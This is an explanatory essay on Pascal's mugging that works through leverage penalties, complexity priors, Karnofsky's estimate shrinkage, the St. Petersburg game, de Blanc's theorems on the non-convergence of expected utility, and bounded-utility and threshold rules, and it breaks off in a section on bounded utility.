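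He would also need to estimate probabilities with extraordinary precision. By his own figures, preventing extinction is worth about 10^14 lives, or 2 × 10^18 days. If the other shop is ten minutes farther away, the extra drive is worthwhile as long as it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 3.5 × 10^−21. No traffic survey could detect a difference that small, or tell him which shop carried the lower risk.

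## Setting the probability against the size of the claim

Most of the calculations so far have given the mugger's claim, M, the same probability whatever number he names. After the meeting, that probability is about 10^−27, whether he threatens 10^30 or 10^40. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal at first gives lower odds for larger offers. To keep his wallet whatever the mugger says next, he has to go on lowering the odds as the offers grow, fast enough to offset their size.

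### How fast is fast enough?

Let m(V) be the probability of M when the stake is V. The mugger can always win if m(V) × V grows without limit as V grows, because however much you would lose by paying, some stake makes the expected loss from refusing larger. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* states the same test in terms of evidence. The commenter considers a set of observations in which only the number n that the mugger says varies. You are vulnerable if, for any amount of utility, some n makes probability times utility exceed that amount.

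Suppose that a threat of 10^20 has a probability of 10^−27, so that refusing costs you 10^−7 of a unit in expectation. What happens as he raises the threat depends on how quickly the probability falls:

| Stake, V | Expected loss if m falls as 1/√V | Expected loss if m falls as 1/V | Expected loss if m falls as 1/V² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 10^−7 | 10^−7 | 10^−7 |
| 10^30 | 0.01 | 10^−7 | 10^−17 |
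| 10^40 | 1,000 | 10^−7 | 10^−27 |
| 10^50 | 10^8 | 10^−7 | 10^−37 |

If m falls as 1/√V, he gets your five dollars once he threatens about 2.5 × 10^35.

If m falls exactly as 1/V, the expected loss stays the same however large a number the mugger names, and your decision depends on the size of that loss. If it were fixed at 10 units instead of 10^−7, you would pay five dollars to anyone who made the threat, whatever number they named, but refuse to pay eleven. One commenter proposed as an axiom that probability times utility must have an upper bound. Another asked how high the bound should be. If it is worth 20 happy years of life, muggers can take your money until you can barely feed yourself, and if it is much lower, you may not bother to save for retirement. The first commenter then suggested a stronger rule, that the product must shrink to zero as the utility grows.

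A fall of 1/V² obeys that rule, and larger threats then work *less* well. The mugger's best plan is to name a modest figure, which might still succeed. If you gave the threat of 10^20 a probability of 10^−15, refusing would cost 100,000 units and you should pay, although raising the threat to 10^30 would cut the expected loss to 10^−5. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends priors that penalize large utilities, and concedes that they can still lead you to take some long shots. ("Dogmatic" here means extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken.)

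If m falls fast enough as the stake grows, you can justify keeping your money without appealing to the unseen counter-mugger, K, or the tempter, T, since both only make paying less attractive. But k and t have to fall as well, or you would burn money for fear of K once the stake was large enough.

### Huge numbers with short names

Yudkowsky's machine uses a form of Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. This complexity prior gives a hypothesis a lower probability the longer the computer program needed to express it, measured in bits (binary digits). The penalty looks strict, since 20 extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable, and 100 extra bits make it 2^100, or about 10^30, times less probable.

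For most numbers, that is enough. A typical 31-digit number has no description much shorter than its own digits, which take about 100 bits, so mentioning it lowers a hypothesis's probability by a factor of about 10^30, roughly the size of the number. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* may have had this in mind when claiming that a prior based on simplicity gives a statement involving the number N a probability of at most 1/N. That is roughly right for a number picked at random, but the mugger can choose 3^^^^3, which a short program can compute. Even if the number and the rule for the arrows take 100 bits to describe, m falls by a factor of only about 10^30, which is tiny compared with 3^^^^3.

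The rest of the mugger's story also takes bits to describe. If describing the world outside the Matrix and the being who lives there takes more than 332 bits, the prior is below 10^−100, which is low enough to dismiss a threat to a googol (10^100) lives. It is also low enough to dismiss Bostrom's offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which 60 bits would roughly cancel. But cancelling a threat to a googolplex lives would take a description of about 3.3 × 10^100 bits, which is far more than the number of atoms in the known universe and far more than the mugger's story needs.

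In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky considered penalizing hypotheses for running time and memory as well as length. This would make the mugger's claim very improbable, since simulating 3^^^^3 people takes a great deal of both. But it would also favor the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes much less computation to simulate than galaxies do. Yudkowsky called the penalty a hack and asked whether explanations that require more computation really are less likely to be true.

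### How many people can decide the fate of many?

In the 2007 thread, Robin Hanson suggested a reason for the probability to fall that doesn't depend on how numbers are described. Few people can be in a position to decide the fate of very many others, so you should think it unlikely that you are one of them. Yudkowsky later called this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

It comes from counting. Suppose that each person's fate can depend decisively on at most 100 people's choices. In a world of N people, there are then at most 100N links between somebody who decides and somebody whose fate is decided. A person who decides the fate of V people uses up V of those links, so there can be at most 100N/V such people. The chance that a randomly chosen person is one of them is at most

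(100N/V) / N = 100/V.

This falls as 1/V, whether or not V has a short name. It applies equally to M, K, T and the idea that typing QWERTYUIOP will destroy the world, because you would have the same power over the same number of people if any of them were true.

A leverage penalty isn't enough by itself. If you give the mugger a probability of exactly 1/V of saving V lives, he can point out that you would be saving one life, on average, for five dollars, which is a bargain. You could even haggle. For a penny he might save V/500 people, which at a probability of 500/V is again one life on average. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with a complexity prior. In the running example, that means multiplying the old prior of 10^−30 by 1/V. If each life is worth one unit and hearing the threat makes M a thousand times as probable, the expected loss from refusing is

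10^−30 × 1/V × 1,000 × V = 10^−27 units,

whatever number he names, and you keep your five dollars.

The counting argument assumes that you are a random member of whichever world is real, which is open to dispute. Compare a world whose only inhabitant meets a mugger with a world of V people, one of whom meets a mugger, and suppose that the two worlds start out equally probable. In the large world, your chance of being the one who meets the mugger is 1/V, and this factor is the penalty. But some philosophers hold that your existence is itself evidence for worlds with more people, in proportion to their population. On this view, called the self-indication assumption, you first multiply the large world's weight by V, which cancels the penalty of 1/V.

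### Pascal's Muggle

In 2013 Yudkowsky described a problem that could arise even if the penalty is justified. A poorly dressed man offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. You answer that your chance of affecting so many people is about one in a googolplex, and keep your money. Then his clothes turn into black robes and the sky tears open in blue fire. You still refuse, and you would refuse even if he rearranged the planets and observatories confirmed it. Yudkowsky calls someone who reasons this way a Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

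The Muggle's arithmetic is correct. The probability of seeing all this if the man is telling the truth is at most 1. If the chance of dreaming or hallucinating such a scene is one in a billion, the likelihood ratio is at most a billion, and the odds against him still have practically a googol zeros. A lifetime of miracles wouldn't be enough either. If your eyes take in a million bits a second for a century, they receive about 3 × 10^15 bits. Even if every bit made his story a trillion times as probable, the combined ratio would be about 10^(4 × 10^16), which is far less than a googolplex. With a prior of one in a googolplex, as with a prior of zero, nothing you could ever see would persuade you.

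A more general objection is that an event isn't less probable because it would be terrible. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb, suggested that its heat might start a runaway reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. Their answer depended on reaction rates and radiation, not on how many people were alive. If the population had been twice as large, it would have been absurd to halve the probability of a fire.

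Hanson's argument can accommodate this case because it concerns your position, not how bad the outcome is. If 100 physicists were deciding the fate of 2.3 billion people, a random person had about a 4 × 10^−8 chance of being one of them. But the physicists knew who they were. That knowledge cancels the penalty, but it isn't evidence about nitrogen, so they still had to do the calculation.

Yudkowsky says the same about much larger stakes. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, and on a generous estimate the galaxies we could reach might support 10^80 centuries of life. He puts the prior chance of being among the few who can affect all of it at about 10^−68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and you would get far more by looking around the room, as long as hardly anyone else in the history of the universe sees a room like yours.

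The complaint succeeds when the stake is too large for the evidence to cancel the penalty. A few days after the Muggle turns the man down, a colleague at his physics institute finds some simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. He works out that if they are true, our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, who depend on what we do now. So he concludes that the equations must be wrong, rejecting a proposed law of physics only because a lot would depend on it.

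### Updating anyway

Yudkowsky's attempted repair starts from the observation that the Muggle should still update, even if he can't be convinced. Suppose that you begin at 1/V and the torn sky has a likelihood ratio of a billion. Then the probability that the man is telling the truth is 10^9/V, and the expected number of lives saved is

10^9/V × V = 10^9.

So you think he is almost certainly lying, and you pay him anyway. You would do the same if he offered to save 3^^^^3 people, because V, the size of the payoff, cancels out. The mugger can influence you only by showing you better evidence. This also makes the dark energy equations less of a problem, since the Muggle could act on them without believing them.

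But the figure of a billion lives uses the leverage penalty without the complexity prior. If you include the factor of 10^−30 for the mugger's story, the torn sky is worth only 10^−21 lives, and you would still keep your five dollars. To change that, he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5 × 10^30. Further miracles might not provide it, since anyone hallucinating a hole in the sky could also hallucinate the planets moving.

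Yudkowsky found the reasoning "a bit suspicious", and disliked the idea of paying while claiming a probability of 10^9/V that it would do any good. If the sky really opened, he would sooner conclude that his prior had been wrong, because someone with sensible priors should practically never see strong evidence for a hypothesis that they singled out in advance and thought almost impossible. Suppose you gave a claim odds of one in a quadrillion, and then saw evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of a billion. Bayes' rule takes you to one in a million, but Yudkowsky would take the evidence as a sign that one in a quadrillion was a mistake.

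His imaginary mugger argues that if a torn sky would convince you, and a torn sky can't have a likelihood ratio above some number R, then you must already give his story a probability of roughly 1/R. For any R that a human life could supply, V/R is still enormous, so the mugger concludes that you should pay now, before he tears the sky.

Yudkowsky replies that he would revise his prior only if he really saw the evidence, not if he were asked to imagine it. He admits that this is incoherent by the standards of probability theory, but thinks a mind with limited computing power can't avoid such incoherence. For example, a mathematician might give a conjecture a 50% chance of being true, then raise it to 91% when someone shows her a lemma that makes the conjecture look obvious. The lemma already followed from her axioms, but she hadn't worked that out.

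This is a reasonable description of how people change their minds, but it doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before a machine abandons its prior, or what the new prior should be. Even people who accept the general idea can disagree about how much evidence is enough. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* also allows a limited mind to be inconsistent, but its author thinks that merely hearing a person make the claim is enough to abandon a prior like one in 3^^^^3. The author calls the leverage penalty "a crude hack" that adjusts the probabilities because people treat the utilities as fixed. He or she would refuse the man in the alley at first but pay him once the sky tears, since somebody who can do that has no need to lie for five dollars. Yudkowsky described the problem as wide open, and said he endorsed the two penalties together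 because he couldn't find a better prior.

### Lower odds for a larger offer

You could also insist, without any theory, that larger promises are less believable. Baumann argues against Bostrom that Pascal's confidence in the mugger should fall faster than the offer rises. He points out that Pascal does lower his odds for the 20,000 livres, and that the mugger doesn't object. Pascal goes wrong later, when he says "one in 10 quadrillion" and then lets the mugger choose the reward. This loses him a variant of Baumann's number game called "Still The Very Simple Game", in which you name n, I name m, and I win if m × 1/n is greater than 1.

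An example from *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* supports Baumann. Suppose you say there is a 1 in 10^30 chance that the mugger will deliver, whatever he promises, and he then promises to do an easy card trick. You should now think it about 80% likely that he will. So you have to update your probability when you hear what he is promising.

The reply on the same page is that the mugger isn't offering to do the trick by ordinary means. If he has to use magic, the card trick is about as unlikely as the quadrillions of days, because both require him to have magic. If his magic can produce *any* finite amount of happiness, the size of the promise hardly affects its probability.

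The probability that the mugger delivers V is at least the probability that his powers are unlimited, multiplied by the probability that someone with such powers would keep a promise of that size. If he is no less honest about large promises, that product doesn't shrink as V grows, so it sets a floor. With a floor of 10^−40, a promise of 10^42 happy days is worth at least 100 days, even if you think most muggers are lying. Baumann's argument therefore works only if Pascal gives unlimited powers a probability of zero or thinks that the reliability of a being who has them falls at least as fast as 1/V. The fact that swindlers pick numbers to suit their victims doesn't establish either condition.

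Hiller and Hasan let Pascal try out Baumann's strategy in their sequel to Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal refuses to give any odds until he has heard the reward. The mugger says that's fine, and asks for a formula instead. Pascal decides that the chance of getting x days of bliss is

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

The probability that the mugger will deliver x days falls roughly as 1/x, so no promise has an expected value of more than a millionth of a day, while the wallet is worth a full day.

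The mugger then introduces his Boss. Whenever he promises x days, she will have 2^x other people silently make Pascal the same promise. If he promises 150 days, each of their promises is worth about 1.3 × 10^−7 days in expectation, but there are about 1.4 × 10^45 of them. Even though Pascal gives the story about these people only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion of being true, their promises are together worth about 2 × 10^20 days in expectation. Pascal had set his odds according to the size of one man's promise, but the total on offer is now x × 2^x days.

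So Pascal changes the formula, replacing x with 2^x, and calculates that the whole scheme is worth about 10^−25 days. That figure relies on his assumption that the mugger is very unlikely to promise a large number. But once the mugger has promised x days, the 2^x people with odds of about 1 in 10^6 × 2^x are together worth about x/10^6 days. Pascal now gives their story one chance in 10 quadrillion, which reduces the value to x/10^22 days. A promise of 10^24 days is then worth 100 wallets. To be safe, he would need a formula that falls at least as fast as x × 2^x rises.

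Pascal could find such a formula, as the mugger admits. But the mugger asks what reason he has to prefer the new formula, apart from wanting to keep his wallet, and Pascal can't think of any. He considers refusing to give probabilities at all. The mugger asks what else he would refuse to give them for, which is a fair question for someone who makes all his decisions by expected utility.

A leverage penalty would give Pascal an independent reason. Hanson's argument is based on the number of other people affected. Bostrom's mugger offers the happy days to Pascal himself, but Pascal could apply the same argument to days. In a life of 10^24 days, very few days can decide what happens on all the others, so it would be surprising if today were one of them. This version has the same problems as the original penalty. One is that Pascal still wouldn't believe in the happy days after living through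 a million of them.

### Shrinking a poorly supported estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that you shouldn't take an estimate of expected value literally when little evidence supports it. He argued that you should combine the estimate with a prior based on what you already know about similar offers, and that the vaguer the estimate, the closer the result should stay to the prior.

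Suppose that what five dollars achieves follows a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 unit, so that about two thirds of offers fall between −1 and 1. Someone gives you an estimate of X units, with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of s. Your revised estimate is then

X / (1 + s²).

If a careful trial estimates a charity's value at 10 units with an error of 0.5, you should expect 10/1.25 = 8 units. If a rough guess gives the same estimate with an error of 10, you should expect 10/101, or about 0.1 units.

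Karnofsky applied this to the mugger by letting the error grow with the claim. If s equals X, the revised estimate is X/(1 + X²), which is about 1/X for a large X and so shrinks as the promise grows. A promise of 1,000 units is worth about a thousandth of a unit, and a promise of 10^30 units about 10^−30.

The revised estimate therefore depends on how fast the error grows. If s grows only as the square root of X, the estimate rises towards 1 but never exceeds it. If s stays at 10 however much the mugger promises, the estimate is X/101, which he can make as large as he likes. It is reasonable to expect a stranger's wilder promises to be less accurate, but Pascal needs the error to grow fast enough to limit the estimate.

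The result also depends heavily on the choice of a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance that five dollars achieves even 40 units is below 10^−349. Such a prior passes the growth test easily, but only because the chosen curve puts so little probability in its tails. Evidence can still shift the estimate, at least if measurement errors also follow a bell curve. A trial that found 40 units with a standard error of 0.5 would bring the estimate to 32, whereas no evidence could change the Muggle's mind.

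Karnofsky later wrote that a vast possible gain neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one. He objected to charities that rely on the size of the gain without a strong argument that a donation would help bring it about.

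## Checking that the expected values exist

A leverage penalty limits how much any one hypothesis can add to an expected utility. But an expected utility sums over every possibility, and infinitely many small contributions may not add up to any number. The running example avoided this problem because its table had columns only for the mugger's claim, M, the unseen counter-mugger, K, and the tempter, T. A complete table would have a column for every way that paying or refusing five dollars might lead to a huge payoff, including ways no one has mentioned.

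### A mugging without a mugger

Kindly, the reader who thought the mugger had told you nothing new, commented on *Strongmanning Pascal's Mugging* (2013), by the LessWrong user Pentashagon, that the version with no mugger was the scariest. Kindly pointed out that even before reading the comment, you could have formed the hypothesis that sending Kindly $5 by PayPal would save 3^^^3 people in the Matrix from torture and get them candy instead. You can invent a hypothesis like this for any act. Each is very improbable, but Kindly asked how you could show that *every* one of them has too little expected benefit to matter.

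Another reader, Paul Crowley, remarked that this "rules out game-theoretic solutions". If there is no mugger, you can't doubt his motives, worry about your reputation for paying, or discourage him by committing never to give in to blackmail.

Yudkowsky agreed with Kindly that this was the real core of the problem, and was surprised Bostrom had left it out. McCabe's keyboard example raises the same problem. He typed QWERTYUIOP because he saw "no entanglement", meaning nothing that linked those letters to deaths rather than to lives saved. Another commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* argued that each action has an infinite range of conceivable rewards and punishments, so the incentives must balance.

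In 2007 Yudkowsky objected that a machine has no reason to calculate exactly the same prior for opposite hypotheses. He later added, in his reply to Kindly, that the hypotheses would also have to keep cancelling each other out after every piece of evidence you came across for the rest of your life. For example, one overlord might kill people if you type QWERTYUIOP and another might kill them if you don't, and the two might start out exactly equally likely. You then notice that those letters are the top row of your keyboard. An overlord who wanted you to type them might have arranged that, but so might one who wanted to tempt you. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the layout were exactly as likely in both cases, and you would need another coincidence for everything else you have ever seen.

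As far as anyone can tell, McCabe is still right to go on typing. Nobody knows which overlord the keyboard layout favors, so there is no better reason to give up typing than to type the letters all day. But an expected utility maximizer can't rely on this ignorance alone. It has to add up the contributions of all the overlords, and that sum may not exist.

### A game worth more than any of its prizes

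Bostrom made his mugger's powers finite to avoid the infinities in Pascal's wager. But an act can have an infinite expected value even if all its possible payoffs are finite. The usual example is the St. Petersburg game, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* goes back to a problem that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. In the modern version, you toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, you win 2^n units of utility. (The prizes are in utility because people might care less about each extra dollar as they get richer.)

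The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2^n, so the expected value is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

Each possible length of the game adds 1 unit to the expected value, and the game has no maximum length. If it were limited to ten tosses and paid nothing for ten tails, it would be worth 10 units. With a limit of 1,000 tosses, it would be worth 1,000. The full game is worth more than any limited version, so an expected utility maximizer would give up any finite amount to play. Yet she has a three in four chance of winning no more than 4 units, and only a one in 512 chance of winning more than 1,000.

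The encyclopedia quotes Joyce's observation that the player prefers the gamble to every one of its own payoffs. If she won 1,024 units, she would hand them back, plus a fee, to play again, and she would do the same whatever she had won. A bookmaker could therefore keep charging her for a game no better than the one she had just played. In the thread beneath *Pascal's Mugging*, Neel Krishnaswami cited a more general result by Vann McGee. If an agent has unbounded utility and thinks that infinitely many states of the world are possible, someone can construct a Dutch book against it, which is a set of bets that the agent accepts but that together guarantee a loss.

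Imaginary benefactors can produce the same sum as the coin. Suppose that for each positive integer n, there is a probability of 10^−30/2^n that some being will give you 10^30 × 2^n units if you raise your left hand. Each being adds 1 unit to the expected value of raising it, so the total is infinite even though the probability that *any* of them exists is only 10^−30. A leverage penalty that only divides the probability by the stake can leave you with this same series, which is another reason to combine the penalty with a complexity prior, as Yudkowsky does.

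An infinite expected value for raising your left hand isn't a reason to raise it, because raising your right hand could have infinite expected value too. If some beings would also punish you for raising your left hand, the expected value of raising it may not even be infinite.

### When the order of adding changes the answer

Suppose there are infinitely many muggers and counter-muggers, none of whom you have met. Each mugger adds 10 units to the expected value of paying, and each counter-mugger subtracts 10. If you pair the first mugger with the first counter-mugger, the second with the second, and so on, every pair sums to zero, and paying is worth −5 after subtracting your five dollars. But you could instead set the first mugger aside and pair the second mugger with the first counter-mugger, the third with the second, and so on. Every counter-mugger still has a partner and everyone is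 still counted exactly once, but the first mugger's 10 units are left over, so paying is worth 5.

You might hope that this happens only because the contributions never get smaller. So let the nth being have a probability of 10^−30/2^n and a stake of 10^31 × 2^n/n, which makes his contribution 10/n. The odd-numbered beings are muggers and the even-numbered ones are counter-muggers. Here are two ways to add them up:

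| Order of adding | First six contributions | Total | Net value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mugger, then one counter-mugger | 10 − 5 + 3.33 − 2.5 + 2 − 1.67 | 6.93 | 1.93 |
| One mugger, then two counter-muggers | 10 − 5 − 2.5 + 3.33 − 1.67 − 1.25 | 3.47 | −1.53 |

Each total covers the whole endless series, so both rows eventually include every being. Paying has the higher expected utility if you add the beings in the first order, and refusing does if you add them in the second.

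You can get any other total too. The muggers' contributions alone (10 + 3.33 + 2 + ...) grow without limit, and the counter-muggers' fall without limit. To reach a total of 1,000, you add muggers until you pass 1,000, then one counter-mugger, then more muggers until you pass 1,000 again, and so on. The contributions keep shrinking, so the total settles at 1,000. For a total of −1,000, you do the same with the roles swapped.

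You could at least argue for adding a coin's outcomes in the order of the tosses, but the beings have no such order. You could start with the simplest hypothesis, but which one is simplest can depend on the language you describe them in, so you might have to pay if you used one language and refuse if you used another. Infinitely many possibilities on both sides may therefore leave you with no definite total, so they don't guarantee the balance of incentives that the commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* supposed.

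### De Blanc's theorem

These examples use probabilities and stakes chosen to cause trouble, and you might expect a sensible prior to avoid it. Peter de Blanc, a mathematician with whom Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the mugging in 2006, proved that a large class of priors can't. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), de Blanc represents an act as a whole number that an agent puts into its environment, and the result as the whole number that comes out. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and knows what each produced. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

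- The agent's hypotheses include every computable environment that is consistent with its data. An environment is computable if some program gives its output for every input.
- Each of these environments has a positive probability, and a computable function sets a positive lower bound on it. The bound could be 2^−n for the nth program, for example. The probabilities themselves don't have to be computable.
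- Utility is unbounded, and its size, ignoring plus and minus signs, is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function. Any unbounded utility function that a program can compute meets this condition.

It follows that the expected utility of every input the agent hasn't tried is undefined. The proof resembles the St. Petersburg game, with computer programs in place of coin tosses:

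1. Number all the programs. Run the first x of them on the input you are considering, and let B(x) be the largest output from any that finish.
2. No computable function can stay above B from some point on. If one did, you could add a constant to get a computable function F that is above B everywhere. Now write a program that finds its own number, p, and outputs F(p). This program is one of the first p, so B(p) is at least F(p), which contradicts the assumption that F is above B.
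3. Turn each program that finishes into a hypothesis about the environment. For inputs you have already tried, the hypothetical environment returns the known results. For any other input, it returns an outcome whose utility is at least as large, in size, as the program's output.
4. The lower bound on the probability of these hypotheses shrinks at a rate that a program can compute. B overtakes every computable function again and again, so infinitely many hypotheses have a stake larger than 1 divided by their probability.
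5. Each of those hypotheses contributes at least 1 unit, positive or negative, to the expected utility. A sum with infinitely many such terms never settles on a finite number, whatever order you add them in.

The function B is related to the busy beaver function, which gives the length of the longest output a program of a given length can write before it stops. Pentashagon used the busy beaver function to construct a mugging. For five dollars, a mugger runs a program you choose, and if it ever stops, you gain one unit for every digit it wrote. Pentashagon argued that the largest possible payoff grows faster than your doubts can. A reader objected that multiplying this payoff by a positive probability gives a positive number, but not necessarily one worth five dollars, and Pentashagon conceded the point. De Blanc's fourth step fills a similar gap in the argument about his own agent by showing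 that the stakes grow faster than the probabilities shrink.

De Blanc's first result is about a single input. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends it to policies, which are complete plans for how an agent will respond to everything it perceives. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. An agent that takes both Bostrom's promise and Yudkowsky's threat at face value would be in the second case.

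Utility in the 2009 proof depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, and compares it to caring about your perception of your family and friends but not about them. The assumption fits the happy days in Bostrom's version, which Pascal would experience himself, better than the simulated people in Yudkowsky's, whom you would never see. De Blanc thinks it may be possible to generalize the argument, but he leaves open whether it holds for other kinds of utility function.

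The second assumption in the 2007 proof matters more for the mugger. A prior that combines a leverage penalty with a complexity penalty doesn't satisfy it, because the probability of a hypothesis then falls as its stake grows, and B grows too fast for that probability to have a computable lower bound. If every hypothesis about a stake of V gets a factor of 1/V, the stakes cancel and the remaining complexity factors can add up to a finite number. An agent with this prior can have definite expected utilities, a protection that a complexity prior alone doesn't provide, but it would also be as hard to convince as Yudkowsky's Muggle.

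### What the meeting changes in the full sum

At a stake of 10^30, the meeting raised the contribution of the mugger's claim from 1 unit to 1,000, which made paying worth 994 units. But if the full sum didn't converge before the meeting, it still doesn't, because changing finitely many terms can't make a sum converge.

The meeting also changes the probabilities of other hypotheses, but it can't eliminate the ones that prevent the expected values from existing, because De Blanc's 2009 proof applies after any finite amount of experience. Observing something can't make an environment less probable if that environment was certain to produce it. Infinitely many environments fit your experience so far and then go on to produce enormous stakes, and this would still be true if you saw the mugger tear open the sky.

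So the figure of 994 holds only if you ignore everything except M, K and your five dollars. The meeting still makes M more probable than K, but if you consider every hypothesis, as de Blanc's agent does, you can't infer from this which act has the higher expected utility.

If the expected utilities don't exist, maximizing expected utility can't require Pascal to pay, but it can't require him to refuse either. It also can't require him to carry an umbrella when it looks like rain, because forgetting the umbrella has endless conceivable consequences too.

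### Attempts to restore the comparison

When Krishnaswami brought up the St. Petersburg game in 2007, Yudkowsky answered that a casino has finite resources, so you can limit the game without limiting your utility. Jeffrey, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, similarly says that anyone offering the game "is a liar", because nobody has an unlimited bank. If the bank has 2^265 units, a little more than half a unit for each atom in the known universe, it can pay in full for games of up to 265 tosses. Those games contribute 265 units to the expected value. If the bank pays out everything it has after any longer game, that adds one more unit, so you should pay no more than 266 to play.

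This works if you are certain of the limit. But Hájek and Smithson point out that even a tiny chance that the bank can keep its promise makes the expected value infinite again. If that chance is 10^−30, each possible length of the game contributes 10^−30 units instead of 1, but the total still grows without bound. Even with a finite bank, the expected value can be enormous. If you give a probability of 10^−30 to a bank that holds 3^^^^3 units, the game is worth far more than 3^^^3 units.

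Yudkowsky's stranger denies having any such limit. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* observed that 3^^^^3 people wouldn't fit into the part of the universe that anyone's actions could reach. The threat is therefore impossible if our physics also holds outside any simulation, but the commenter added that this isn't a very reasonable assumption. De Blanc lists using a smaller set of hypotheses as one way to escape his result, but you would have to give the excluded worlds a probability of zero, which no evidence could raise.

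A better defence is to compare acts by the differences between their payoffs. A St. Petersburg game and the same game with an extra unit of utility for playing both have infinite expected value, but the second leaves you one unit better off however the coin lands. Subtracting the payoffs for each outcome before adding anything up shows this difference. Perhaps nearly all the troublesome hypotheses cancel in this way, just as a loss that follows whatever you answer cancelled in the decision table.

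The hypotheses in de Blanc's 2007 proof cancel when you compare paying with refusing, if both are untried, because each hypothesis gives the same result for every untried input. But the problem comes back if we make a small change to the third step of his proof, so that the environment gives the enormous outcome only if you pay, and some fixed, ordinary outcome if you refuse. This extra rule is easy to program, so the lower bound on the probabilities still shrinks at a computable rate. Infinitely many hypotheses again contribute at least 1 unit each, now to the difference between paying and refusing. Swapping the two acts gives hypotheses whose contributions have the opposite sign.

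Comparing differences therefore works for the two coin games, where you know exactly how the payoffs are related. It would also work for the mugger if your answer could matter in only a few ways. But Kindly's hypotheses are all about what your answer might cause, so subtracting one act's outcomes from the other's doesn't remove those hypotheses.

The chance of a better offer may not justify keeping your five dollars. In the earlier example, waiting for a rival mugger was worth 10,000 units, about ten times as much as paying now. But suppose that after each rival there is a 1% chance of another, just as credible, whose stake is a thousand times larger. Waiting for the second rival is then worth 100,000 units, waiting for the third is worth a million, and so on without limit. Someone who always waits for the better offer never pays anyone, so she never gets any of these benefits.

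Paying now could also lead to better offers. The commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* who imagined a mugger round the corner adds that you might persuade the present mugger to give you even more, and says this "explosion of possibilities" is basically what de Blanc describes. If the mugger might reward you for paying by introducing you to a richer friend, who has a richer friend of his own, and so on, then paying has an endless series of growing benefits too.

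## Choosing a decision rule

Suppose you stop adding hypotheses at some point and decide on the few that you can assess. After the meeting, the mugger's claim, M, has a probability of 10^−27, and the unseen counter-mugger, K, is still at 10^−30. You can leave utility unbounded and pay. You can put a limit on utility, so that no two outcomes differ by more than some number B. Or you can treat every probability below a threshold as zero. With B at 10^20 and the threshold at 10^−15, the rules compare like this:

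| Rule | Net value of paying at V = 10^30 | Net value of paying at V = 10^40 | What would make you pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded utility | 994 | about 10^13 | a large enough number |
| Bounded utility | about −5 | about −5 | evidence that raises m − k above 5 × 10^−20 |
| Small-probability discounting | −5 | −5 | evidence that raises m to 10^−15, if the stake is large |

Under the last two rules, the mugger gains nothing by threatening a greater harm, but both rules have consequences that some philosophers find harder to accept than paying him five dollars.

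### The devil's tickets

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket 0.1% less likely to work.

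| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 × 10^−22 |

Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. About 12,000 more would lower your chance to 10^−27, the same as the mugger's.

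Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond. A *reckless* theory ranks some long shot above any sure good, however tiny the chance, if the payoff is large enough. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. A *timid* theory sometimes ranks a payoff above every larger one that is very slightly less likely. If you are neither reckless nor timid, you prefer each ticket to the one before but don't prefer the last ticket to the first, so your preferences aren't transitive. If you also prefer the first ticket to the last, the devil can charge you a penny to swap back and then start again.

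An expected utility maximizer whose utility is unbounded in years of life never stops trading. Suppose instead that x years have a utility of x/(x + 1,000), which is always below 1 and equals 1/2 at 1,000 years. An agent with this utility function stops after six trades, with a 99.4% chance of a million years. That seems a sensible place to stop, but the agent would refuse the seventh trade even if it offered 10^50,000 years.

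With a threshold of 10^−15, an agent who otherwise values every year equally accepts 34,521 trades and refuses the next, which would take her chance below the threshold. She has then swapped a guaranteed year of life for a one in a quadrillion chance of 10^34,521 years. Her rule protects her from the mugger, but it still lets the devil reduce her chance of any more life to almost nothing.

### A limit on utility

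If B is the largest possible difference between two outcomes, refusing can't cost you more than B whatever number the mugger names. Paying has the higher expected utility only if

(m − k)B > c.

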